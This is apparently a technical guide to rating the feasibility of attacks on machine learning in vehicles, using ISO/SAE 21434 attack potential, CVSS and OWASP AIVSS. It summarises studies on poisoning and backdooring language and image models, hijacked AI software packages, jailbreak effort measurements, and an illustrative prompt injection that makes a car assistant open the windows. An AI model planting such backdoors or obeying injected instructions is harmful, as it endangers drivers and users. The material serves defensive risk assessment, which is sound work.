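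To test whether poisoning such a small share of the data is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model give a targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen in 60% of cases. A second attack, which made a filter flag a targeted picture as indecent, worked in more than 90% of cases. Both attacks targeted particular pictures known in advance, which is easier than creating a trigger that has to work on any stop sign. The researchers did not poison any public dataset, and they found no traces of such an attack in the two they searched.

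An attacker who poisons Wikipedia has to time the edit to within about an hour, whereas one who owns an expired domain does not need to know the download date. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes twice a month, copying articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles by making them shortly before each article is copied. The estimate does not account for limits on editing or bans on suspicious accounts.

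### How many poisoned examples an attack needs

Earlier research expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger training sets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The larger models also received up to 20 times as much clean text.

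The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size tested. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A developer therefore cannot rely on more training data to dilute the poisoned documents.

The planted backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which Anthropic describes as low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not show that the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, a different backdoor made models switch to answering in German. Such training almost removed this behaviour from one model and greatly weakened it in another.

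In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour, which survived later training on clean data. They trained language models from scratch on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when a file path containing a certain company's name appeared. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. That took about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With a rare text string as the trigger, the rate was 10.5%, and with only 2,500 documents it was 1.4%, in a single training run. A rater who cites "250 documents" for any harmful behaviour goes beyond the evidence.

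The number of poisoned documents matters less for the rating than it seems. An attacker can generate 250 documents in a day, and the main obstacle to generating even 500,000 is computing cost. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into the training data. This difficulty belongs under window of opportunity and, if the data sources are confidential, also under knowledge of the target.

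Purchased data is usually a smaller set for fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model), where tens of poisoned examples can be enough. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the set contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. They note that developers often get such data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but that researchers have studied this route less.

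### Pretrained models from a public hub

A camera developer may fine-tune a general image model on its own pictures of signs. Fine-tuning on clean pictures can activate a hidden backdoor rather than erase it. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built a poisoned model that looks normal when the attacker releases it. The backdoor appears only after the developer has trained the whole model on clean pictures, and it then worked in up to 97% of cases. Six of the seven defences they tried either did not reliably remove the backdoor, made the model much worse, or let the backdoor return. The seventh worked, but only on one family of models.

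The attacker has to anticipate what the developer will use the model for and collect a small set of similar pictures, which is easy for traffic signs. Two other conditions are harder to meet in an attack on a car: the trigger has to work on a physical sign, and the developer has to choose the poisoned model. The trigger in the experiments is a faint pattern spread over the whole digital picture, so the result does not carry over directly to a yellow square on a sign. The experiments also begin after the developer has chosen the poisoned model, so they do not measure how likely that choice is.

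The attack potential table has no factor for the chance that a developer will use the compromised model. An attacker can raise this chance by copying a popular model under a similar name or by taking over a trusted publisher's account, and the rater can score the work this takes. Whether the developer will use the model still remains uncertain, so the rater can record an assumption about it next to the rating. A developer that uses one named model from one publisher can record that fact instead.

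A model file stored in pickle, a Python format for objects such as trained models, can also run hidden code when it is loaded. Tidjon and Khomh list pickle among the most severe causes of vulnerabilities in machine learning software. This attack doesn't require poisoning the model's behaviour, and the rater should treat it like a malicious software package.

### Hijacked software packages

Attacks on software packages already happen in practice. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) traces the attack to a maintainer's compromised account and links it to the methods the group had used against a security scanner five days earlier. The library had more than 95 million downloads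 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The second version ran its malicious code whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes code that again ran every time Python started and looked for cloud and build-system credentials.

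In all three incidents, the malicious code stole credentials. The accounts of the March attack list keys, passwords and cloud access, and mention no altered model or training set. LiteLLM and Agent Framework are also mainly used to build applications, not to train camera models. The incidents show that attackers can obtain publishing rights for widely used packages, but to poison a model this way, an attacker would still have to find the training data on the developer's systems and change it unnoticed. Stolen cloud credentials could provide access to that data, so a team should treat a past credential theft as a new starting point for the attack path.

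### Whether waiting counts as elapsed time

Suppose a carmaker sends pictures of signs to a labelling contractor, and a proficient attacker works there. In this illustrative rating, expertise scores 3, and knowledge also scores 3 because the carmaker shares the labelling instructions under a non-disclosure agreement. The window of opportunity is moderate and scores 4 because the attacker has access to the pictures for less than a month. Equipment is standard and scores 0. The attacker needs one week to prepare and insert the poisoned pictures, but the carmaker does not retrain the model until five months later.

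| Reading of elapsed time | Time | Other factors | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week of active work | 1 | 10 | 11 | high |
| Active work plus the wait for retraining | 17 | 10 | 27 | very low |

ISO/IEC 18045 has a finer time scale, on which five months score 15 points, but the resulting total of 25 still means very low feasibility.

One can argue for counting the wait. The factor includes carrying out the attack, which is arguably not complete until a car misreads a sign. The word "elapsed" also suggests calendar time, and a long wait gives the developer more opportunity to discover the poison.

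The purpose of the rating supports the other reading, because attack potential measures what an attack requires of the attacker. Waiting requires neither skill nor money, and the attacker can do something else in the meantime. Yet counting the wait would add 16 points, twice what the table gives for requiring experts in several fields. It would also let a carmaker improve its rating by retraining less often, although the attacker's work would stay the same. Elapsed time should therefore include only the time the attacker's own work takes.

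Under this rule, computing time and days spent under a query limit still count, because they are part of the attacker's own work. If the attacker can perfect the poison only by trying it on the carmaker's own retrained models, the months between attempts count too. An attacker who can test the poison on a public model does not need those attempts.

The rater should account for the risk of discovery under window of opportunity, considering how long the poisoned pictures have to stay in the dataset and whether the developer's checks would find them first. If the checks reliably remove them before training, the window is "none" and the path gets no score. Otherwise, the contractor example scores 11 and its feasibility is high. The team should record the five months separately, because that is the time available for removing the poison.

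### Where to place the attack vector

The attack-vector-based approach requires a single attacker location, but a poisoning attack with a trigger has two. For example, the attacker plants pictures on a website, and somebody later puts the trigger, a yellow square, on a sign. The CVSS values below are calculated for high attack complexity, no required privileges and no user interaction.

| Place used for the vector | Rating from the vector alone | CVSS-based rating |
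|---|---|---|
| Website that supplies training data (network) | high | 2.22, medium |
| Sign in front of the camera, treated as adjacent | medium | 1.62, low |
| Sign in front of the camera, treated as physical | very low | 0.52, very low |

Complexity is high because the attacker does not control whether the developer collects the pictures. A rater who also classed the developer's download as user interaction would count the same obstacle twice, lowering the first CVSS value from 2.22 to 1.62 and the rating to low.

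It is better to rate the attack vector at the data source, because the difficult part of the attack happens there, as do the checks that could stop it. A backdoor also doesn't always need an attacker near the product. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the victim's own request supplied the trigger, an ordinary file path. A backdoor in a camera model could likewise respond to a common advertising sticker that strangers have already put on signs.

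Another problem with placing the vector at the source is that every attack through a public website gets a high feasibility rating, however carefully the developer checks the data, because the approach cannot account for data controls. For attacks during development, the team should use the attack potential approach. If a customer asks for an attack vector, the team should state which place it refers to.

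### What provenance checks justify

Provenance means where data or software came from and who has changed it since. The next table rates the four entry points for a developer without special controls, again with illustrative values.

| Entry point | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures on a website the attacker owns | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | high |
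| Pictures at a labelling contractor | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 | high |
| Pretrained model on a public hub | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 17 | medium |
| Hijacked package, used to alter training data | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 23 | low |

Jin and colleagues have published their code, so a proficient attacker may be able to prepare the pretrained model. The sum would then be 14, which is still medium. In the last row, the window of opportunity scores 10 because the attacker needs publishing rights and then access to the training data. If the attacker had working credentials for the data store, the window might score 4, and the sum would be 17, which is medium.

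A control should change the rating of the factor it affects. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, reveals whether a picture has changed since the publisher listed it. Checking hashes prevents attacks through expired domains, except on pictures the attacker altered before they were listed. Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now provide such hashes. However, the check also discards many harmless pictures. Of 2.9 million pictures still online from one dataset, only 1.1 million matched the original, and most of the others failed because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A developer who turns off the check to keep the other 1.8 million should get no credit for the hashes in the rating.

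For data from a contractor, the carmaker could have three people label each picture independently and discard any picture on which they disagree. An attacker would then need several accounts or accomplices, which can justify raising the window of opportunity rating from 4 to 10. The sum is then 17, which means medium feasibility. If the carmaker labels the pictures itself and keeps the instructions within one team, the knowledge rating also rises to 7, and the sum of 21 means low feasibility. An attacker already working in that team would still have easy access, so that case needs a separate attack path.

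Inspecting a random sample helps only with small datasets. If 50 of 1,000 pictures contain the yellow square, a reviewer who looks at 100 has a better than 99% chance of seeing at least one. In the largest training set used by Souly and colleagues, a reviewer who read 10,000 documents would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones, assuming documents of similar length. A reviewer who sees a poisoned example may also fail to recognise it.

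Different package checks catch different attacks. *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (The Decoder) reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions of March had no matching release in the project's official code repository, so a comparison would have exposed them. In October, the attackers used stolen access tokens both to submit and to approve the malicious packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). A check for project approval alone might have let them through. Fixing each package's exact version and waiting some days before updating protects against both attacks, provided somebody discovers the malicious version during the wait.

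Good results on ordinary test data should not change the rating. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on standard tests because those tests did not contain the trigger. A team that wants a backdoor detector or clean fine-tuning to count in the rating can plant a backdoor in a copy of its own model and test whether the defence detects or removes it, much as Schröder and Breier measured a backdoor for automated driving. Until the team has done this, the rating should depend on who can change the data, the model and the software before training.

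## Rating natural-language attacks on language models

A prompt injection can be a single ordinary sentence. In that case, the attacker does not need access to training data or a printed pattern, and there is almost no effort for the five attack potential factors to measure.

A car has a voice assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads the driver's messages aloud and can use tools, which are functions the model calls to do things such as set a destination or open the windows. An attacker sends the driver a message containing an instruction to open the windows. When the driver asks for new messages, the model treats the instruction as the driver's own request and carries it out. The example and its ratings are illustrative.

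### A sum of zero or one

A layman with a phone can write and send the message within a day, so elapsed time, expertise and equipment all score 0. The attacker needs the driver's number, but knowledge of the target covers only information about the product, so it also scores 0. The window of opportunity scores 0 if the message can arrive at any time and 1 if it has to arrive during a particular drive. The sum is 0 or 1, so the feasibility is high.

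In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) adapted the ISO/SAE 21434 procedure to Google's Gemini assistants and rated 14 attack scenarios. They rated likelihood by averaging six factors instead of summing them. The sixth factor is how much the victim has to do. Thirteen scenarios were rated "very likely". Phishing was the exception because the victim still has to hand over a password or card number. The risk ranking therefore came almost entirely from the impact ratings. Secretly streaming video of the user was a critical risk and deleting a calendar entry a medium one, although both took the attacker the same work. Google has since added several layers of defence.

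The next table shows how much a defence has to achieve before the car assistant's rating changes. Knowledge and equipment score 0 in every row.

| Attack on the car's assistant | Time | Expertise | Window | Sum | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message makes it read out a false traffic warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | high |
| A message opens the windows during a drive | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | high |
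| The same, with a filter that an expert needs a day to get past | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | high |
| The same, with a filter that takes the expert a month | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | high |
| The same, with a filter that takes the expert five weeks | 17 | 6 | 1 | 24 | low |

If a filter raises the effort an attack needs from writing one sentence to a month of expert work, the attack's feasibility rating stays high. Another week of work drops the rating to low, skipping medium, because Annex G's time scale jumps after one month.

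The planned ISO/IEC 25959 is unlikely to help soon, since its table is for image recognition.

### Direct and indirect attacks

In a direct attack, the window of opportunity describes access to the assistant, because the attacker is the user. An owner who tries to talk their own car's assistant into lifting a speed limit has unlimited access and scores 0. A stranger has to get inside the car to speak to its assistant, which can score 10. If a plain request is enough, the sum is still only 10, so the feasibility remains high.

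In an indirect attack, the attacker needs access to the channel that carries the instruction, not to the car. If anyone can send the driver a message, the window of opportunity scores 0. If the assistant reads only messages from known contacts, a stranger has to take over a contact's account first, and "moderate" (4 points) may be reasonable. This restriction doesn't stop an attacker who is already a contact. Nassi et al. point out that a spouse, boss or coworker may want to know where the victim is, and they doubt that many users choose strict settings for calendar invitations.

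In a hospital, direct access to an assistant for clinical staff may require a staff login, but anyone who can send a referral letter that the assistant summarises has indirect access.

An indirect attacker also has to wait until the victim asks for the messages. This wait should not count as elapsed time, just like the wait for retraining in a poisoning attack. A team should rate direct and indirect attacks as separate paths, because a login or a locked door makes only the direct attack harder.

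### What still distinguishes the attacks

Several measurements can separate attacks that share a "high" rating:

- The number of skilled person-hours needed to find a wording that works. Hours show differences within a single day, and they do not shrink when several people share the work.
- The success rate per attempt.
- Reuse, meaning whether the same text works for other requests, drivers and cars. Nassi and colleagues note that extending their attacks to more victims takes little more than sending more invitations.
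- Detection, meaning how often the operator notices an attempt and whether it then stops the attacker.

Scores designed for AI vulnerabilities include some measures of this kind. Adding these measures to the attack potential sum would lose the detail again, so a team should report them next to the rating. *RMF* (2024), Schröder and Breier's study of machine learning in vehicles, likewise gives the attacker's effort as four values that must be interpreted individually.

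### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a message that fails once may work later. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 2% success rate, the probability P of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A defence that lowers the rate to 0.1% reduces P to about 10% for 100 tries, but P is still about 86% for an attacker who can make 2,000 tries. A low success rate per try therefore protects the product only if something limits the number of tries.

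Automated attacks can make many attempts. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it answered a request it had refused.

The formula holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the 2% is an average over many cars, and 2 cars in 100 have a setting that always lets the message through while the others always block it. A hundred tries on one car then have a 2% chance of at least one success, not 87%. For an attacker who learns from each failure, the formula gives too low a probability.

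Detection also breaks the assumption that tries are independent, because it can end the series. If each try has a 2% chance of succeeding and each failure carries a 5% chance that the operator blocks the attacker for good, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, even with unlimited tries. A driver who receives 100 strange messages will probably notice. An attacker who sends one message to each of 100 drivers is less conspicuous, but if all the cars run the same model, the results are likely to be similar, so the tries are still not independent.

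### Measured effort against safeguards

The best figures on person-hours come from tests of safeguards against misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across a range of prohibited requests. It compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the specialists needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long.

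Both times are under a day, so both score 0 for elapsed time. The 10 minutes went into finding and applying an already public weakness, which is a follower's task, while the seven hours went into developing a new bypass. If somebody published the new bypass, a follower could probably use it in far less than seven hours, until the developer blocked it.

The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but the time this took varied widely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker from the institute said it took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others'. Requests outside biology were often much easier to get through. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Upgrading an assistant to a more capable model is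 therefore not, by itself, a reason for a carmaker to lower the feasibility rating.

Newer models can still be jailbroken within hours. In 2026, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, cites OpenAI's system card in reporting that the institute also broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, sometimes within hours. OpenAI's own automated search for such bypasses used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, a measure of how thoroughly the developer looked, not of how much work an attacker needs. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but this comparison with its own earlier model does not include an attack time that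 a rater could use.

The tests covered different kinds of request, so the six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours for the older model do not show that progress has stopped.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured cost instead of expert time. In July 2026 they tested each of four models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of misuse. The lower limit for the last two models comes from the project's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

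| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, close to the 2% in the example above. Because the draws were random, the formula applies reasonably well and gives about an 84% chance that 100 draws include at least one universal attack. When experts made the attacks, the universal share rose to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5. A success rate therefore means little unless the rater also records who made the attempts.

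A search that finds no successful attack does not prove that a model is secure. Timm and colleagues did not include attacks that adapt to the target's answers in their search, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood it.

None of these figures applies directly to the car. The testers tried to obtain content that the models should refuse to produce, whereas the attacker wants the assistant to open the windows, which is an ordinary function. An injection may therefore take much less effort than the published hours suggest. On the other hand, an attacker who wants prohibited content can switch to a weaker model, but one who wants to open a particular car's windows has to attack the model the carmaker chose. The carmaker should measure the effort on its own assistant, with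 its own tools and filters.

### Splitting the "high" band

An organisation can divide the band from 0 to 13 into smaller bands, for instance 0–3, 4–9 and 10–13. This takes little effort and would show that the one-day filter in the car example had improved the rating.

However, new boundaries cannot separate attacks with the same sum, and many plain-language attacks score 0. The time scale would also need steps below one day to distinguish 10 minutes from seven hours. The organisation would then have to extend its risk matrix and explain to customers why its "high" differs from theirs. Splitting the band helps track one product's progress but does little to rank different attacks on that product.

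### Rating the strongest defence

A team can also rate the effort of beating the strongest defence on the attack path. This rating reflects work on defences and suits systems with several barriers in a row. OpenAI describes its safeguards as a series of barriers, arguing that severe harm requires several successful steps and that a barrier can still stop an attacker who completes one of them.

The effort an attack requires is difficult to estimate. Nassi and colleagues reassessed their attacks assuming the assistants had a set of new defences. They judged that an attacker would then need AI expertise, a cluster of GPUs, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. This lowered the likelihood to "unlikely" and left no risk above medium. They did not test these estimates, and they gave all five classes of attack identical scores, although the number of defences proposed for each class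 ranged from one to five. The new average is 7/6, or 1.17, just below the limit of 1.2. If the preparation took less than a month, the average would be 1.33 and the six risks rated medium would become high.

The strongest defence counts only if the attacker cannot go around it. For example, a filter on text messages does not stop an instruction in a calendar entry. A team should therefore give credit for a defence only if every path to the harm passes through it. That credit should not exceed the number of expert hours the defence has withstood in a test.

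### Taking feasibility as given

The remaining option is to assume that somebody will find a wording that works, leave the feasibility at "high", and limit what the assistant can do. The institute's record of breaking every system it tested supports this assumption. The result also stays valid as attackers improve, because an assistant without access to the door locks cannot open them, whatever the message says. Rules that base risk treatment on severity take the same approach.

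Restricting an assistant's permissions can remove useful functions. Nassi and colleagues propose a policy under which the assistant cannot start other functions after it has read outside content. This would prevent a driver from using the assistant to navigate to an address in a message. Asking the driver to confirm each action preserves the function, but people may confirm out of habit. Permissions are also harder to list than they seem, because the team has to count everything the assistant can reach, including through other software. In the Gemini attacks, an instruction that entered through the calendar triggered the home controls and other apps on the phone.

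For tools that could cause serious harm, limiting permissions is the safest approach, because it does not require estimating how long a filter will resist attacks. Person-hours and success rates are still worth recording for the remaining functions. In the car, the team could make the windows open only after the driver presses a button that the model cannot operate. A message alone could then no longer open them, even if an attacker easily found the right wording. The false traffic warning would still score 0, since the assistant needs no tool to read it out.

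## Scoring machine learning vulnerabilities with CVSS and its AI extensions

Companies usually rank known flaws in their products by CVSS score and pass these scores on to customers. A TARA team may therefore receive a CVSS score for a component that contains a machine learning model, or have to produce one, for example for a flaw that lets strangers' messages control a car assistant. CVSS suits some machine learning flaws much better than others.

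### What CVSS 4.0 measures

A CVSS score reflects the severity of one vulnerability, according to the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). It does not measure the risk in a particular use. A flaw in an image decoder has the same base score in a museum guide app as in a car that uses a camera to decide when to brake. CVSS version 4.0 clarifies that the base score alone should not be used to assess risk, according to the security company Rapid7 (2023).

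FIRST, a US non-profit organisation that supports computer security incident response teams, owns CVSS. Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023 and has four groups of metrics.

| Group | Metrics | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | attack vector, attack complexity, attack requirements, privileges required, user interaction; impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability | gives the base score |
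| Threat | exploit maturity: attacked, proof of concept or unreported | lowers the score if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw |
| Environmental | the base metrics again, adjusted to the user's own system, and the importance of that system | raises or lowers the score |
| Supplemental | safety, automatable, recovery and three others | none |

In FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the threat group can lower the score, for example if there is neither a known attack nor public exploit code. According to FIRST, the calculation assumes the most severe values until somebody supplies such information, so a base score is a worst case.

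*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* adds attack requirements, a metric for conditions that have to hold in the target. Attack complexity now covers only protective measures that the attacker has to get past. Impact also has two parts, one for the vulnerable system and one for "subsequent" systems that the attack reaches through it.

CVSS covers safety in two places. The supplemental safety metric records whether an attack could injure people, but it does not affect the score. In the environmental group, a product's user can rate the integrity or availability impact on a subsequent system as "safety", which raises the score. A supplier's published base score includes neither rating, so it does not reflect whether an attack could injure people.

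Version 4.0 also derives the whole score from a table of metric combinations that experts ranked by severity. It has no separate exploitability formula like the one that Annex G takes from version 3.1.

### Two cases, metric by metric

The first case is a flaw in a software library that loads model files. Cato Networks (2026), a security company, reported two such flaws. NVIDIA's NeMo framework silently removes a safety check, and in the widely used library PyTorch, the check itself is broken. Both flaws let an attacker's code run when somebody loads a model file the attacker has prepared.

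In the second case, the stop-sign sticker, the sign recognition is the vulnerable system and the brakes are a subsequent system. All values are illustrative.

| Metric | Flaw in the model-loading library | Sticker on the stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | network | adjacent, by analogy |
| Attack complexity | low | low: no protective measure to get past |
| Attack requirements | none | present: suitable light and viewing angle |
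| Privileges required | none | none |
| User interaction | none: a service loads uploaded files automatically | none |
| Confidentiality | high | none |
| Integrity | high | low or high |
| Availability | high | none |
| Subsequent systems | none | none, or high integrity impact on the brakes |
| Base score | 9.3, critical | 2.3 to 7.0, low to high |

Because a library can end up in many products, FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) advises scoring its vulnerabilities for a reasonable worst case, here a service that loads files without any user action. If an engineer has to open the file by hand, the attack vector becomes local and user interaction "active", and the score falls from 9.3 to 8.4. Exploit maturity can also lower the 9.3, to 8.9 if only a proof of concept exists and to 8.1 if there is no known exploit.

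The same sticker attack can defensibly receive three different scores, depending on how the scorer judges its integrity impact. If the scorer considers one missed sign a limited error, the integrity impact is low and the score is 2.3. If the scorer reasons that the function fails at its only task, the impact is high and the score is 6.0. If the scorer also counts a high integrity impact on the brakes, the score rises to 7.0.

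A defence may also leave the score unchanged. Suppose the carmaker adds a filter that the pattern has to get past, which raises attack complexity to high. All three scores stay the same because the scoring table puts attacks with either or both obstacles in the same class.

### Why the library flaw fits and the sticker does not

The library flaw is a mistake in specific versions. The developer can correct the check and publish a new version, and the attack no longer works once users update. The model's weakness to the sticker has no such fix. Retraining the model may make patterns harder to find or less reliable, but some will probably still work, and the new model may fail on patterns that the old one resisted.

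The library attack also works every time under the stated conditions, whereas a sticker may work on only one approach in three, or on only one of four car models. CVSS has no metric for success rate. Its Attack Requirements metric has the same value, "Present", for a pattern that fails only in heavy rain and for one that works only for ten minutes at sunset.

The impact fields are the hardest to score. Code execution lets the attacker read data, change it and stop the system, which corresponds to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The sticker reveals no data, alters no stored data and leaves the function running. Integrity is the nearest field because the output is wrong, but the harm is a collision. Scorers can record that harm with the environmental safety value, but each of them first has to decide that a misread sign is an integrity impact on the brakes.

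### A study of 56 attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether common scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They used CVSS and three other systems to score eight published attacks from each of seven classes, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, evasion and poisoning.

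Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) proposed the scores. The researchers averaged the values for each factor, checked the models' reasoning, and questioned a model when it seemed to have misunderstood a factor. They also measured how much each factor varied within a class.

| Scoring system | What varied, and what did not |
|---|---|
| CVSS | attack vector "network" for 55 of 56 attacks; privileges and user interaction mostly "none"; only attack complexity varied much |
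| DREAD, five factors scored up to 10 | damage mostly 7 to 9, discoverability 5 or 6; reproducibility varied by up to 21% within a class |
| OWASP Risk Rating, 15 factors | attacker's skill mostly 6 or 7, motivation 7 or 8 |
| SSVC, a decision tree with four levels of urgency | proof of concept for 53 of 56 attacks; 47 of 56 in the most urgent level |

The eight evasion attacks received only two CVSS scores, 7.5 and 5.9, and the difference came entirely from attack complexity. All eight alter text, so their scores provide little evidence about attacks that use stickers. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that existing scoring systems are inadequate for adversarial attacks. They suggest adding success rates and more levels for factors such as complexity.

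The data support a weaker conclusion, because the eight prompt injections received CVSS scores from 5.9 to 9.3, across three severity bands, even though single factors varied little. Some of the uniformity also comes from how the attacks were chosen. Attacks from research papers nearly always have a proof of concept, and attacks on online models nearly always come over a network. The study did not score ordinary software flaws for comparison, so it cannot show that attacks on language models vary less.

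The scoring method is another limitation. Averaging three scorers reduces variation, and the models tended to repeat values. GPT-4o gave the first two attacks identical ratings under one system and changed them only when the researchers asked for distinct ones. The researchers checked the method against published ratings for nine known software flaws. Seven CVSS ratings matched exactly, but only one SSVC rating did. The published ratings had been online for years, so the models may have reproduced them from their training data.

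The results also contain an error, since two jailbreaks with identical CVSS metrics have different scores, 7.5 and 7.1. The study used version 3 of CVSS, so it did not test attack requirements or the safety metrics.

### Whether a model should have its own identifier

A CVSS score usually accompanies an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. Security specialists disagree about whether trained models should have CVE entries.

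In September 2025, NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argued against assigning CVE identifiers to models. CVE policy defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by a crafted input is still working as its developers trained it, and that the fault lies with the application that failed to control access or detect the input. It compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a form field. The identifier goes to the application that passed the commands on, because the database worked as designed.

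NVIDIA also proposes a practical test, which is whether an identifier helps users find and fix a problem in one particular model. An entry stating that a model is open to adversarial inputs fails this test, since the same is true of every model. NVIDIA allows one exception for deliberately backdoored models, which may deserve identifiers because each is a specific file that users can recognise and replace.

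One argument for identifiers is that models differ in their weaknesses. The random search by Timm and colleagues, for example, found universal jailbreaks for some models and none for others. A record tied to a model version could warn buyers about such differences. Developers who fine-tune a public model also inherit its weaknesses, and they need a common name for the affected version whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

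The comparison with SQL injection is also weaker than it looks. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands apart, but no filter reliably separates harmful pictures from harmless ones, and a carmaker cannot control who puts a sticker in front of the camera. Assigning the flaw to the application therefore makes somebody responsible for it without giving them a way to fix it.

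The existing entry CVE-2019-20634 lies close to the boundary. It concerns an e-mail filter from the security company Proofpoint that revealed its classifier's scores in message headers. Attackers could use the scores to build a copy of the classifier and then write e-mails that the filter would rate favourably. Although the entry covers an attack on a model's decisions, it is compatible with NVIDIA's position because it names the product and the developer could hide the scores.

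NVIDIA's test is a sensible rule for the public list, provided that "fix" includes replacing one model version with a better one. A rater who searches the list will find the library flaw but probably not the sticker, so a missing entry is not evidence that a model resists attack.

### OWASP's scoring system for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has developed an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that adds to the CVSS score. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools, so it applies to the car's voice assistant but hardly to a camera that only recognises signs.

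The scorer first determines the CVSS 4.0 base score, B. Ten factors then describe the agent, each with 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full:

- autonomy, or acting without human approval
- access to external tools
- control through natural language
- use of context from its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- opacity, or how hard its decisions are to trace
- memory that persists between sessions
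- changing identities or permissions
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

The sum of the ten factors is F. Two formulas give the result:

Uplift = (10 − B) × F/10 × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

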